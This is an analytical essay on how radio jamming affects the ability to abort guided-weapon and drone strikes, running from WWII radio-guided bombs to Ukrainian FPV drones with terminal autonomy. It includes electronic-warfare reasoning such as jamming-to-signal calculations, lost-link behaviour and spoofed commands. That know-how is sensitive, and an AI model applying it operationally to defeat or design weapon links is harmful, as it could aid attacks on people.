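# Jamming, Self-Guiding Weapons and the Chance to Abort a Strike

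## What an abort requires and how jamming prevents it

Radio jamming means transmitting interference strong enough to stop a receiver from picking out the signal it needs. Armed forces have used it against remotely steered weapons since 1943, when Germany began dropping bombs that an airman guided by radio, and both sides use it heavily in the Russo-Ukrainian war. If jamming breaks the link between a weapon and its operator shortly before impact, the operator can no longer steer the weapon or call off the strike.

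An *abort* calls off an attack after launch and before impact, whether the weapon then turns away, returns or crashes harmlessly. Soldiers have long needed to distinguish this from ceasing to shoot. In the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002), a list of short radio calls that US forces share, "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets guided missiles already in flight continue to their targets, whereas "hold fire" is an emergency order that includes destroying those missiles.

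People disagree about whether humans will keep the power to abort a strike. Some argue that dense jamming pushes militaries towards weapons that find or follow targets on their own in the last part of the flight, when nobody can call them off. Others argue that links that are harder to jam, and rules built into the weapon for stopping an attack, can preserve a human's power to cancel. Much of the disagreement is about the last metres and seconds of the flight.

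### One drone strike, from request to impact

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft with four propellers and an explosive charge. Its operator wears goggles that show the view from its camera and flies it into the target. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the author's six months as a foreign volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas. In the best conditions, about 15 minutes passed between the request for a strike and the impact.

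The team could refuse a request because of weather, a technical fault or known interference. Jajcay's success rates, calculated with and without the refused missions, imply that it refused between three and five requests in ten. Stopping a strike at this stage wastes the least, but a refusal is not an abort because nothing has left the ground.

After launch, the operator flies using the camera picture and knowledge of the terrain, while a navigator gives directions by voice. The navigator usually sees video from the drone and from other aircraft tracking the target. During this part of the flight, the operator can abort simply by turning away. But the operator cannot pause the flight to think, because these drones cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger above a target.

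The *terminal phase* is the last part of the flight, from finding or locking on to the target until impact. Jajcay's team tried to steer the drone by hand during this phase. Close to the ground, hills and buildings block the radio signal from an operator who may be 10 kilometres away, so operators sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. Neither a person nor a computer was in control in those last moments, so the strike could no longer be aborted, even though no artificial intelligence was involved and, in some cases, no jamming.

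In newer drones, software controls this phase. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision as image recognition that lets a drone memorise a target's appearance and stay locked on even if the target moves. A Telegram channel published a Ukrainian drone's video, reportedly intercepted by Russian forces, that shows the sequence from the operator's side. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the display showed several signal losses early in the clip. At 56 seconds, a menu showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of a target. By 1:02, "Aim" had changed to "Attacking", and the drone flew in with no further input.

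The attack came about six seconds after the prompt. A person could have stopped this strike before launch, on the way, or by declining to confirm. After the lock, a person can stop a strike only if a cancel command exists and can still reach the weapon.

### A reason to cancel, and a way to send the command

An abort needs a reason and a working channel, and the two can fail separately.

The reason to abort may come over the *video link*, the channel that carries the camera picture back to the operator. The operator may see someone walk up to the vehicle, or see that the tank is a decoy or a wreck. (Most of the sorties Jajcay flew were against targets that another weapon had already hit.) The reason may also come from elsewhere, so an operator with a blank screen can still learn that the strike should not happen. The navigator's second aircraft may have a better view, a nearby unit may report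 that the vehicle is its own, or headquarters may announce a ceasefire.

An abort order travels over the *command link*, which carries instructions from the operator to the weapon. If this link fails while the video still works, the operator can watch the strike but cannot intervene. An operator who loses only the video can still abort, either in response to information from another source or as a precaution.

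An operator who can abort a strike will not necessarily choose to. The Institute for the Study of War notes that live video should in theory help FPV operators tell civilians from soldiers. But Russian operators have hit plainly civilian targets so often that the practice is known as "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry found that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

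### Why a jammer near the target blinds the weapon first

A jammer can disrupt a communication link only at its receiver, which is always in a different place from the transmitter, according to GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from a textbook on electronic warfare. The command link's receiver is in the drone, and the video link's receiver is at the operator's station. As the drone flies towards a defended target, its command receiver gets closer to the jammer, while the video receiver stays kilometres behind.

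Distance matters so much because a radio signal in open space weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled. Course slides from the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* write out the power that reaches the receiver from the radio and from the jammer, and divide one by the other. The wavelength and the receiver's own antenna affect both signals alike, so they drop out. What remains, if the two transmitting antennas are equally good at concentrating their signal, is the *jamming-to-signal ratio*, which expresses how much stronger the jammer is than the wanted signal at the receiver:

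jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Suppose the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer. The operator is 20 times farther away, so the jammer's signal is 20² = 400 times stronger at the drone. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so this one is 26 decibels.

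At the same moment, the jammer that swamps the command link has no distance advantage against the video link, because the operator's antenna is about 10 kilometres from both the drone and the jammer. If the two also transmit with equal power, the ratio of jamming to signal at that antenna is roughly 1, or 0 decibels.

A link can survive a jammer stronger than its signal, depending on how much interference the receiver tolerates. In one of the Academy's classroom problems, a radio-guided missile stays under control until the jamming is about 17 times stronger than the signal (a signal-to-jamming ratio of 0.06). The operator can also move the transmitter closer to the receiver. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, in the electronic-warfare journal JED, argues that planners should give this distance as much weight as the jammer's strength, because a transmitter that moves close enough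 will "burn through" the jamming. Halving the distance makes the signal four times stronger, but it also brings the operator closer to the enemy.

The formula assumes open space, so it probably overstates the strength of an operator's signal to a low-flying drone, which has to cross 10 kilometres of hills and buildings. Jajcay recorded that enemy jamming caused 31 percent of the team's sorties to fail. About 3 percent more failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning.

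The geometry makes the command link likely to fail first, but a determined enemy can make the video link fail first by using more power, or an antenna that concentrates the interference on the operator's side of the front. 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, said Russian front-line jamming now concentrates on the video channel to blind the operator just before the strike, even where control of the drone still works. Operators call the effect a "curtain" because it covers the picture on their monitors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian forces enhance reconnaissance UAVs with electronic warfare against anti-aircraft drones*. The operator can still send an abort command, but without the video has lost the best source of reasons to send one.

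### The abort window

The *abort window* is the time in which a person can still see a reason to cancel a strike, decide, and get the command through. Jamming shortens this window, as a simple case shows.

Onboard software recognises a target in combat at an average range of 1 kilometre, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. A drone that locks on at that range and flies at 100 kilometres an hour would reach the target in 36 seconds.

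If the command link fails 400 metres from the target, an abort can reach the drone only during the first 600 metres of its approach, which take 21.6 seconds. If the operator's reaction and the signal's transmission together take 3 seconds (an assumption, not a measured figure), the reason to cancel has to appear within the first 18.6 seconds. Without jamming, the operator would have had 33 seconds. No abort can reach the drone in the last 14.4 seconds, during which a person at walking pace covers about 20 metres, enough to leave a house and reach a car parked outside.

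| Lock-on range | Time from lock to impact | Time in which a reason to cancel can still count | Time after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km, link intact | 36 s | 33 s | none |
| 1 km, link fails at 400 m | 36 s | 18.6 s | 14.4 s |
| 2 km, link fails at 400 m | 72 s | 54.6 s | 14.4 s |

The 2-kilometre row uses the longest range that CSIS reported, for optimal conditions. If the designers kept a cancel command, better recognition lengthens the stretch in which the software is steering and a person could still intervene, so it does not shrink the abort window. The earlier systems in the CSIS study recognised targets at only 300 metres. They would have been useless against the jammer in this example, because the operator would have lost the link before the system could lock on to a target.

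By the same square law, a link that tolerates a hundred times more jamming fails at about a tenth of the distance from the jammer. If the jammer is at the target, the link fails 40 metres out instead of 400, and the period without control falls from 14.4 seconds to 1.4, which is less than the time allowed for the operator to react.

A drone steered by hand also can't receive commands during those 14.4 seconds, but without them it will probably crash or miss. The jammer in effect ends the attack, whether or not it should have been stopped. A self-guided drone continues and hits its target. Self-guidance therefore removes an accidental safeguard for whatever is near a jammer.

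### Following a target and choosing one

Flying the terminal phase without human steering is *terminal autonomy*. The term covers two arrangements that take different decisions away from people.

With *lock-on guidance*, a person picks the target on the screen and the weapon then follows it on its own. The Kyiv Independent describes pilots who click on a soldier, bunker or missile launcher while they still have video, so that the drone keeps heading for it even if the connection falters. With *onboard target selection*, the weapon selects what to strike, within an area or class of object that people set before launch.

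With lock-on guidance, a human has already looked at the particular target and approved it, so an abort corrects a mistake or responds to something new in the last half-minute. Losing the ability to abort is much more serious when the weapon selects its own target, because the abort may be a human's first and only chance to judge that target.

US policy's main distinction is between these two arrangements. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon's examples include homing munitions that lock on after launch. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call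 the Pentagon's definition the standard view and note that a United Nations expert group has agreed on a largely similar definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

Whether a weapon is labeled autonomous or semi-autonomous does not determine whether anyone can call it off. The Pentagon's autonomous class expressly includes weapons that operators can override, while a semi-autonomous missile may have no receiver. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a study of US rules, draws a more useful distinction between the control people exercise in advance, through the weapon's design, and the control they exercise during the operation, by terminating an engagement under way. Jamming interferes only with control during the operation.

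A self-guiding drone can also still have a working link. The intercepted clip shows the display changing to "Attacking", so the drone was still transmitting video at that point. CSIS found that Ukrainian operators could generally override autonomous functions. If a locked-on drone has a working command link, its operator can abort the strike until that link fails. By contrast, a *linkless weapon* is launched with no means of receiving commands in flight, so its abort window closes at launch.

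### The argument in four steps

The case that jamming leads to weapons beyond recall runs as follows:

1. Radio links fail near defended targets.
2. Weapons that depend on steering then miss.
3. Militaries therefore choose onboard guidance.
4. A weapon flying without a link cannot be called off.

Jajcay's losses and pilots' accounts are good evidence for the first two steps. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said of a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Those figures call for some caution because the interviewees included manufacturers and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even half that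 improvement would give commanders a strong reason to use autonomous navigation.

All four steps seemed to occur in the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that one jamming system denied the Russian Shahed drones satellite navigation and another cut the radio link of those under direct control. He said the drones were therefore attacking essentially "anywhere", using their own guidance and target acquisition. The attack killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged buildings including the National Opera House and the German Embassy. Beskrestnov inferred the drones' behaviour from where they struck, which is weaker evidence than an examination of their software. Still, he was describing an unwelcome side effect of his own country's defences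 and had little reason to invent it. Nothing suggests that a Russian operator with a working link would have aborted.

Each rival reply attacks a different step.

The most direct objection is that links don't have to fail. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, and Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Radio links can also improve, and an abort message is so short that it may get through where video cannot.

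One reply to step 2 is that a commander whose drones miss can use something else. Jajcay recommends mortars, which jamming cannot stop, and could not remember a single strike on a target beyond their range. This may well be good military advice, but it doesn't preserve the power to cancel a strike, because nobody can call back a mortar shell. The ability to abort is therefore fairly specific to steered weapons, and a drone without a link is no worse in this respect than much of what armies already fire.

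The "therefore" in step 3 can also be challenged, because militaries have other reasons to adopt self-guidance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists speed and cost alongside resistance to jamming as the main motives for autonomy. CSIS adds ease of training, since operators can learn the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. If these motives are strong enough, militaries will adopt self-guidance even where links hold. That would weaken the claim that jamming is the cause, but it would also mean that better links won't prevent adoption.

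A milder objection to the same step is that militaries are choosing the less drastic kind of autonomy. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones forward in Ukraine"), reports that people still fly the drones manually and that software steers only the last stretch. The military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko, in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS or a constant link"), expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, because a drone left to itself over 200 kilometres might threaten friendly troops or civilians. But Kovalenko also describes onboard target selection, in which an operator brings the drone to the right area and the drone then searches for and identifies the target alone.

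There are two replies to step 4. One is that a self-guided weapon may still have its link, as the intercepted video shows. The other is that a weapon without a link can be designed to cancel the attack itself. Designers can give it a *lost-link default*, which determines whether it continues, waits, returns or aborts when the command link fails. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets by themselves when communications fail. Designers can also add *onboard abort logic*, rules that end an attack without a human command when set conditions are met, such as when the software loses sight of the target. These rules can act in the last 14 seconds, when no operator can. However, they cover only situations that someone foresaw and that the weapon's sensors can detect. A drone with no link might abort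 because smoke hid its target, but it would continue its attack if a ceasefire were declared.

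## 1943 to the 1990s: jammed radio bombs, guidance wires and homing missiles

If jamming pushes militaries towards weapons that guide themselves, the effect should already be visible in the 1940s, when Germany and the Allies first fought over a weapon's radio link. Jamming was not the reason Germany developed the Fritz X and Hs 293, bombs that an airman could steer after release. *The Luftwaffe Anti-Shipping Missile Threat During WW II* (Bogart, 1980) describes how the Luftwaffe, Germany's air force, wanted to hit ships from a safer height. Its bombers rarely hit a ship in level flight, and the dive bombers that could hit one had become easy to shoot down.

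Crews dropped the Fritz X, an armour-piercing bomb with four stubby wings, on warships from about 5,500 metres. The Hs 293, a glider with a rocket booster, was meant for unarmoured ships and flew farther. The bombardier used a joystick to line up a flare in the weapon's tail with the ship. A command link carried the joystick's signals to the weapon, but there was no video link because the bombardier could see the flare and the ship directly.

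The bombardier could therefore abort by steering the bomb into the sea. By Bogart's figures, he could shift the Fritz X's point of impact by up to about 500 metres in range and 350 metres sideways, enough to miss any ship if he began the correction early. A fall from 5,500 metres takes at least 33 seconds, about as long as a drone at 100 kilometres an hour takes to fly its last kilometre. The Hs 293 was even easier to abort, since any violent manoeuvre made it stall. But off Salerno, in Italy, an Hs 293 wrecked the hospital ship *Newfoundland*, which carried Red Cross markings. The bombardier could have aborted, but either didn't see the reason to or ignored it.

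The bomber was the weak point because it had to fly straight and level until the bomb hit, so that the bombardier could keep both bomb and ship in view, according to *Fritz X*, an official US Navy history (Cox, 2018). Fighters were therefore the best defence, although smoke also worked very well.

### Finding the signal and jamming it

The bombs did great damage at first. On 9 September 1943 two Fritz X hits sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, which was on its way to join the Allies, and killed 1,393 sailors. During the Salerno landings that month, nearly half the bombs the Germans launched hit or did damage with a near miss, according to an estimate in C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine.

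The Allies had to find a signal before they could jam it. At Salerno they relied on information from prisoners of war and jammed the wrong radio frequencies, which "seemed to improve morale without affecting the accuracy of the missiles". The US Navy then fitted two small warships, the *Frederick C. Davis* and the *Herbert C. Jones*, with receivers that covered a very wide range of frequencies, and sent them to escort convoys along the North African coast, where German bombers often attacked.

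On 6 November 1943 both ships recorded transmissions as lookouts saw bombs being released. On 26 November they jammed many of about 20 control signals, and sailors on deck saw several bombs go out of control. The *Herbert C. Jones* held off jamming long enough to record one signal cleanly, and US laboratories used the recording to design a better jammer. Also on 26 November, an Hs 293 sank the troopship *Rohna*, killing more than 1,000 people.

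Jamming remained difficult. The bomb's antenna picked up signals from above, where the bomber was, better than signals from ships. That partly offset the advantage a jammer usually gains as a weapon approaches it. The bomb's flight usually lasted less than a minute, and the Navy trained its operators to find and jam a signal within 15 seconds.

*Smart Munitions of World War 2* (Goebel, 2024) explains that the Allies also learned to send false commands that forced the bomb's controls to an extreme, making it stall or spiral down. In effect, they used Germany's own command link to abort its attacks. An enemy could do the same to any weapon that accepts an abort command, which gives designers a reason to leave the receiver out.

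### Jamming or fighters?

C.I.C. reports that from the spring of 1944, radio-controlled bombs hit no ship in any convoy that had a jamming escort. Of about 20 bombs launched in the first four days of the landings in southern France that August, one hit. The magazine gives the jammers much of the credit, but it belonged to the service that had built many of them, and Allied air cover was growing in the same months.

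Martin Bollinger, who wrote a book on the bombs, tried to separate the causes. Isegoria's *The Nazi Smart Bombs* (2014), a blog post quoting a magazine article about the book, gives his ratios. At most one weapon in 24 that left a German airfield hit a ship or damaged it by a near miss. The figure was one in 14 for weapons that crews launched and one in nine for those that responded to the operator.

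These ratios imply that, of every 24 weapons dispatched, about ten never left the bomber, about five dropped but did not respond, and eight of the other nine missed. Jamming can't explain the ten that never left, because their bombers turned back or met fighters. It may explain some of the five that did not respond, since a jammed bomb and a broken one look much the same from the air, and it may also explain some of the eight misses. But fighters also caused misses, by forcing the Germans to attack at dusk or at night, when they were measurably less accurate. Bollinger suspects that the Hs 293's own control signals, reflected off the sea, sometimes interfered with its receiver, which would have disrupted the link without any jammer.

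Bollinger calls fighter cover "by far the most important factor". The Germans lost a bomber on about 15 percent of 903 sorties, and 112 of those bombers went down before launching a weapon.

The two accounts disagree most about the landings at Anzio in early 1944. C.I.C. says that jamming sharply reduced the share of hits there. Bollinger considers the early jammers ineffective, and a bomb that responded to its operator was about as likely to hit at Anzio as at Salerno. That comparison may understate the jammers' effect, because it leaves out any bomb they stopped from responding. Both accounts agree that jamming gave ships some protection by the Normandy landings in June. Jamming probably did contribute to the bombs' failure, but only late and as a secondary cause.

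### Wire keeps the operator

Some Germans had expected countermeasures from the start. Bogart recounts that Werner Baumbach, a bomber commander, wanted to stockpile the bombs and use them first against the Soviet Union, whose electronics industry seemed too primitive to respond quickly. Hitler sent them against the Western Allies instead.

Once jamming began to work, designers replaced the radio link with wire in the Hs 293B. Its commands travelled through wire that unspooled from both the bomb and the aircraft, so a ship could not jam them. The Australian War Memorial's *Henschel Hs 293 Guided Missile* describes the wire version, with its spool near the tail, but histories disagree about whether it was used. Goebel writes that Germany converted 200 bombs and used a few in the Mediterranean and against bridges over the Oder in April 1945. Other histories say that the wire version never entered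 service and that the bombs at the Oder were radio-controlled. If the wire version did see combat, it came too late to affect the war.

With wire guidance, the operator can still abort the strike as long as the wire holds. The bomber still had to wait for the impact, however. Jamming was only one reason to use wire. Germany had tested wire-steered glide torpedoes during the First World War, decades before anyone jammed a guided bomb.

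Wire guidance lasted longest on the ground. Germany also developed the X-4, a wire-guided missile for fighters to use against bombers. According to the RAF Museum's *Ruhrstahl/Kramer X-4*, it paved the way for anti-tank missiles that often used wire "for reliability and immunity to countermeasures". Anti-tank crews fired over a few kilometres and could stay where they were until impact, so the wire hardly limited them. Today's fibre-optic drones apply the same principle.

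### Letting the aircraft leave

The United States moved to homing before anyone had jammed a German bomb, and for a different reason. In 1942 the US Navy tested a radio-controlled glide bomb called Dragon. Goebel reports that the Navy quickly gave it up because the launching aircraft would have had to stay nearby until impact. A television-guided version followed, but the cameras of the time were not ready for combat.

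The Navy's next bomb, Pelican, homed on the reflections of a radar beam from the launching aircraft. The crew could not leave immediately because they had to keep the beam on the target. In principle, they could have aborted the strike by switching off the beam, which would have left Pelican with nothing to follow. A strike can therefore sometimes be cancelled even when the weapon has no command link.

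Bat, which entered combat in the spring of 1945, carried its own radar transmitter. It glided on a preset course, locked on near the target and finished the attack alone. The crew could turn for home as soon as they released it, but could not call it back. Crews also used modified Bats against land targets, where the bomb homed on the biggest object its radar detected, a crude form of onboard target selection.

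Bat had no link to jam, but its radar was so easy to deceive that the weapon gradually fell out of use after the war. If an enemy fools a homing weapon's sensor, the weapon may strike something nobody intended, with no operator to stop it.

Officers of the US Army Air Forces had the same complaint about Azon, a radio-controlled bomb that could be steered only left and right. In Burma, where Azons destroyed 27 bridges, crews solved the problem by having a bombardier in a fighter higher up steer the bomb while the bomber that had released it dodged anti-aircraft fire. Germany also planned to have one aircraft launch its Hs 293H and another control it, but dropped the idea because the second aircraft could not have survived near Allied ships. A weapon can therefore stay under human control after the launching aircraft leaves if someone else can safely steer it.

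Hagelkorn, a long-range glide bomb that saw little or no combat, is the German weapon that best fits the claim about jamming. Its designers wanted guidance that would resist British jamming and work beyond visual range. They tried heat-seeking and radio guidance, and later a seeker that homed on Allied radar stations. Of ten bombs tested with that seeker, two were extremely accurate and eight failed.

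### Walleye and the return of the link

A *fire-and-forget* weapon needs nothing from its launcher after release. Bat was an early example. Walleye, a glide bomb that entered US service in 1967, guided itself with a television camera. A crew member picked a high-contrast spot in the camera's picture, and the bomb kept that spot centred as it fell. Ukraine's drones used this kind of lock-on guidance half a century later. After releasing an early Walleye, the crew could turn away but could not cancel the strike. The Maverick missile, whose first versions used the same kind of seeker, followed in 1972, and more than 70,000 have been built.

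To lock on before release, the crew had to fly close enough to see the target. To allow release from farther away, designers gave later Walleyes a data link that sent the picture back to the crew and carried commands to the bomb. The crew could then correct the aim during the flight or steer the bomb into empty ground. The GBU-15, another American glide bomb, had a similar link from 1975. These links restored the power to abort after release, but they also gave the enemy a signal to jam. This suggests that fear of jamming did not govern the design of these weapons, since it would have led designers away from data links.

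Some weapons flew too far or too low for an operator to control them easily by radio. The V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at distant cities from 1944, had no radio control, so there was "no jamming problem or possibility", as C.I.C. put it, and nobody could call them back. At sea, the curve of the Earth limits the range of a direct radio link. A mast 25 metres high has a clear line to a missile 3 metres above the waves for only about 24 kilometres, and beyond that the operator needs an aircraft or some other relay. Israel lost the destroyer *Eilat* to anti-ship missiles in 1967, and Britain lost its destroyer *Sheffield* the same way 15 years later, according to The National Interest's *Did Nazi German Smart Bombs Inspire China’s Missile Force?* Both types of missile found their targets with their own radar, and the aircraft that attacked *Sheffield* turned for home after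 firing.

Speed was another reason to build weapons that steered themselves. A Fritz X fell at up to about 290 metres a second, so it travelled some 70 metres in the quarter of a second that a person might take to react. A bombardier could cope with that delay if the ship was slow, but Bollinger found it "virtually impossible" to hit a ship that was moving faster than 20 knots and could fire back. Steering a missile into a jet by hand would be much harder. The heat-seeking Sidewinder, which US fighters carried from 1956, steered itself.

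### Harpy chooses its own radar

Harpy, an Israeli drone first tested in 1989, goes further than lock-on guidance because it picks the individual radar it attacks. People decide in advance where it searches and what kind of radar signal it seeks. It then flies to that area with an explosive charge, circles while searching for such a signal and dives on the source. It is a fire-and-forget weapon, so no operator approves its choice of radar or calls off the dive.

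Harpy's design is largely a result of its task. Radar crews switch off their radars to protect themselves, so an attacker needs a weapon that can wait over enemy territory and strike when a radar comes back on. A radar's transmissions also make it far easier for a machine to recognise than a tank or a soldier. Even so, West Germany's Dornier failed to develop a workable seeker for a similar drone, and the project ended in 1994. An operator would add little to the search but might notice an occupied building beside the radar, which Harpy's receiver cannot detect. Harop, a later weapon from Harpy's manufacturer, had a camera and let a remote operator choose the target.

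### How far jamming explains the change

On this record, jamming alone explains rather little of the move to homing. The US Navy rejected radio control a year before the Allies first jammed a German bomb, because it wanted to free the launching aircraft from having to guide the weapon. Where jamming was plainly the problem, as with the Hs 293, designers switched to wire guidance, which kept a human in control. Hagelkorn is the clearest case of jamming encouraging homing, but the wish for longer range was also a reason.

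Radio control had other problems too. In Korea, the US Air Force dropped 489 Razons, successors to Azon that operators could also steer to land shorter or longer, and only 331 worked.

Jamming may have mattered more than these histories suggest. Cold War designers knew that an enemy could attack a radio link, and homing missiles avoided that problem as well as letting the pilot escape, whether or not anyone listed jamming as a motive. Wire guidance prevented jamming but didn't free the crew to leave, so it remained in use mainly where crews could safely wait for the missile to hit.

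This history is also an imperfect guide to drones. The strongest early motive for homing was to spare bomber crews from flying straight and level under fire, but an FPV operator sits on the ground, perhaps 10 kilometres from the target. Jamming could therefore be a much stronger motive for homing in Ukraine than it was in the 1940s.

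## 1990s to 2021: weapons that could be called off, and plans for a war without links

From the 1990s, the United States and Israel fought mostly against opponents who could do little to jam guided weapons. American and Israeli crews could usually count on a working link to their weapons, and designers used it to let people change their minds later and later in the flight.

Israel's Delilah missile flies to the target area and can circle there while an officer, usually in the aircraft that launched it, identifies the target from the missile's camera picture. If something looks wrong during the final approach, the officer can order the missile to climb away and make another approach. Aborting this way delays the strike by a few minutes without wasting the missile, which removes one reason to press on with a doubtful strike. Israel first used Delilah in combat over Lebanon in 2006.

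The US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile gained a satellite link in 2004, with the Block IV version. Earlier versions flew to a target loaded before launch, and nobody could redirect them. Controllers can send a Block IV to another target or keep it circling. A flight of 1,500 kilometres takes more than an hour and a half, which gives controllers plenty of time to learn of a reason to cancel from other sources. But they don't watch live video of the approach, so they would probably miss someone who walked up to the target in the last half-minute.

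Crews can divert a laser-guided missile that has no radio receiver. They keep a laser spot on the target, and the missile homes on the reflected light. If a civilian appears, they move the spot onto empty ground and the missile follows, which crews call "shifting cold". Pelican's radar beam offered a cruder version of this in the 1940s. When a crew flies a drone remotely, the instruction to move the spot goes to the drone rather than the missile. The drone may be several kilometres from the target and any jammer beside it.

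Switchblade, a small drone with a warhead that a soldier launches from a tube, gave infantry the same power. US troops were using it in Afghanistan by 2012. After the operator selects a target and the drone locks on, the operator can still cancel the attack, which is called a wave-off, until four seconds before impact. The drone can then attack something else or destroy itself.

At its top speed of about 160 kilometres an hour, Switchblade covers about 180 metres in four seconds. Nobody was jamming it in Afghanistan, but if jamming broke the link 400 metres from the target, as in the earlier example, the operator would be unable to cancel the strike in the last nine seconds at that speed.

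### What late aborts achieved

By August 2013, US operators had waved off Switchblades more than a dozen times to avoid killing civilians. This is one of the few public counts of late aborts, but the rate is unknown because there is no figure for total launches. The Army had sent 75 of the drones to Afghanistan in late 2012 and sent more later. A dozen wave-offs in 75 launches would be about one in six, and a dozen in 1,000 about one in 80.

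The Israeli military has published videos from Gaza in which a missile swerves into open ground after civilians appear. The videos are good evidence that crews sometimes divert missiles this way, but not of how often they do, since the military chose which videos to release.

Even with a working link, a crew may not have time to call off a strike. On 12 April 1999 an American crew attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, with a rocket-powered weapon developed from the GBU-15 glide bomb. A crew member steered it by video. A passenger train reached the bridge just before the weapon did, and at least ten people died. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said the crew member had been staring at the aim point and saw the train with less than a second to go. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the UN's war crimes tribunal considered a longer estimate, but still thought the crew member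 probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The crew then aimed a second weapon at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train.

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a reason to cancel the strike came from outside the crew. A US drone fired a missile at a car that commanders wrongly took for an Islamic State threat. CNN later reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had warned of civilians, possibly including children, only seconds before the missile hit. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

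Late cancellation therefore saved some lives, though probably not a large share of those at risk. Someone had to notice a reason to cancel in time, which was often harder than sending the command.

### LOCAAS and the missing veto

As these links spread, the US Air Force was developing a weapon that could operate without one. From 1998 it worked with Lockheed Martin on the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition that could search for up to half an hour. It scanned the ground with a laser, compared the shapes it found with stored models of vehicles, and attacked whichever match ranked highest on a list of priorities. This onboard target selection went well beyond Harpy's search for radar signals.

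The basic design of LOCAAS did not need anyone to approve its choice of target. Lockheed Martin appears to have added a two-way link late in development that would have let an operator veto that choice. The Air Force cancelled the programme before LOCAAS entered service, so no operator used such a veto in combat.

The Air Force mainly wanted a cheap weapon that it could use in large numbers, and jamming was at most a secondary motive. The planned price of about $30,000 each was based on a production run of 12,000. Giving every munition a link and an attentive operator would have undercut that plan.

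### LRASM and CODE

In the 2010s the Pentagon began planning seriously for enemies who could jam, above all China and Russia. DARPA, its research agency, and the Navy had started work in 2009 on the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). The two wanted a missile that could find a warship even when jamming had blocked satellite navigation and cut off the aircraft that would normally report the ship's position.

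People choose the target before launch, but it can move while the missile is in flight. At about 900 kilometres an hour, a missile takes some 25 minutes to fly 370 kilometres. In that time, a warship travelling at 30 knots could move up to 23 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,700 square kilometres. Without updates, the missile has to search that area and distinguish its target from any other ships there.

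The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that in a test the previous year, an LRASM out of contact with its controllers had decided which of three ships to attack. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous. Both descriptions can be correct, since a missile may have to identify, among several ships, the one a person chose. The person's choice protects nobody if the missile picks the wrong ship. LRASM also has a data link, through which it received target updates in another 2013 test, but it can carry on when the link fails.

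DARPA's other answer was Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme to write software for one person to supervise a group of drones. The drones would share what they saw, divide up the work and send the supervisor only the small amount of data needed for a decision. In tests in Arizona in 2019, real and simulated drones flew together. When they lost communications and satellite navigation, they continued with the mission plan without live human direction, and the supervisor could not have called anything off.

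### Scharre's case for a thin link

CODE's design reflects an argument in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that jamming is rarely total. An enemy may stop a drone from sending smooth video without stopping every message, and some radios resist jamming, although they have less range and capacity. To approve a target, a person may need only a still picture or a short clip, which a link as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem could carry.

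Weapons can strike many targets, such as bridges and runways, without a link because a person can choose those targets before launch. A commander must choose between letting the weapon decide and giving up the attack only if a mobile target appears during the flight and no message can get through.

This argument is good for approvals but weaker for aborts. A drone has to receive an approval only once, and can do so well short of the target, where the jamming is weaker. An abort must be able to reach the drone at any point until impact. If the link fails 400 metres from the target, an approval sent at 1 kilometre would arrive, but an abort sent in the final seconds would not.

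A drone that needs approval does not attack if jamming blocks the message, while one that attacks unless it receives an abort goes ahead. Requiring approval is therefore safer, but the commander loses missions when approvals don't get through.

A thin link also makes it harder to notice a reason to cancel. A supervisor looking at one still picture cannot see a child who runs into the road ten seconds later. The supervisor may also not think hard about the picture. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a US delegation to UN talks as saying that an operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by "reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgment. The delegation was arguing that automation can embody human judgment, but its point applies equally to a supervisor who has a grainy image and several drones waiting for an answer.

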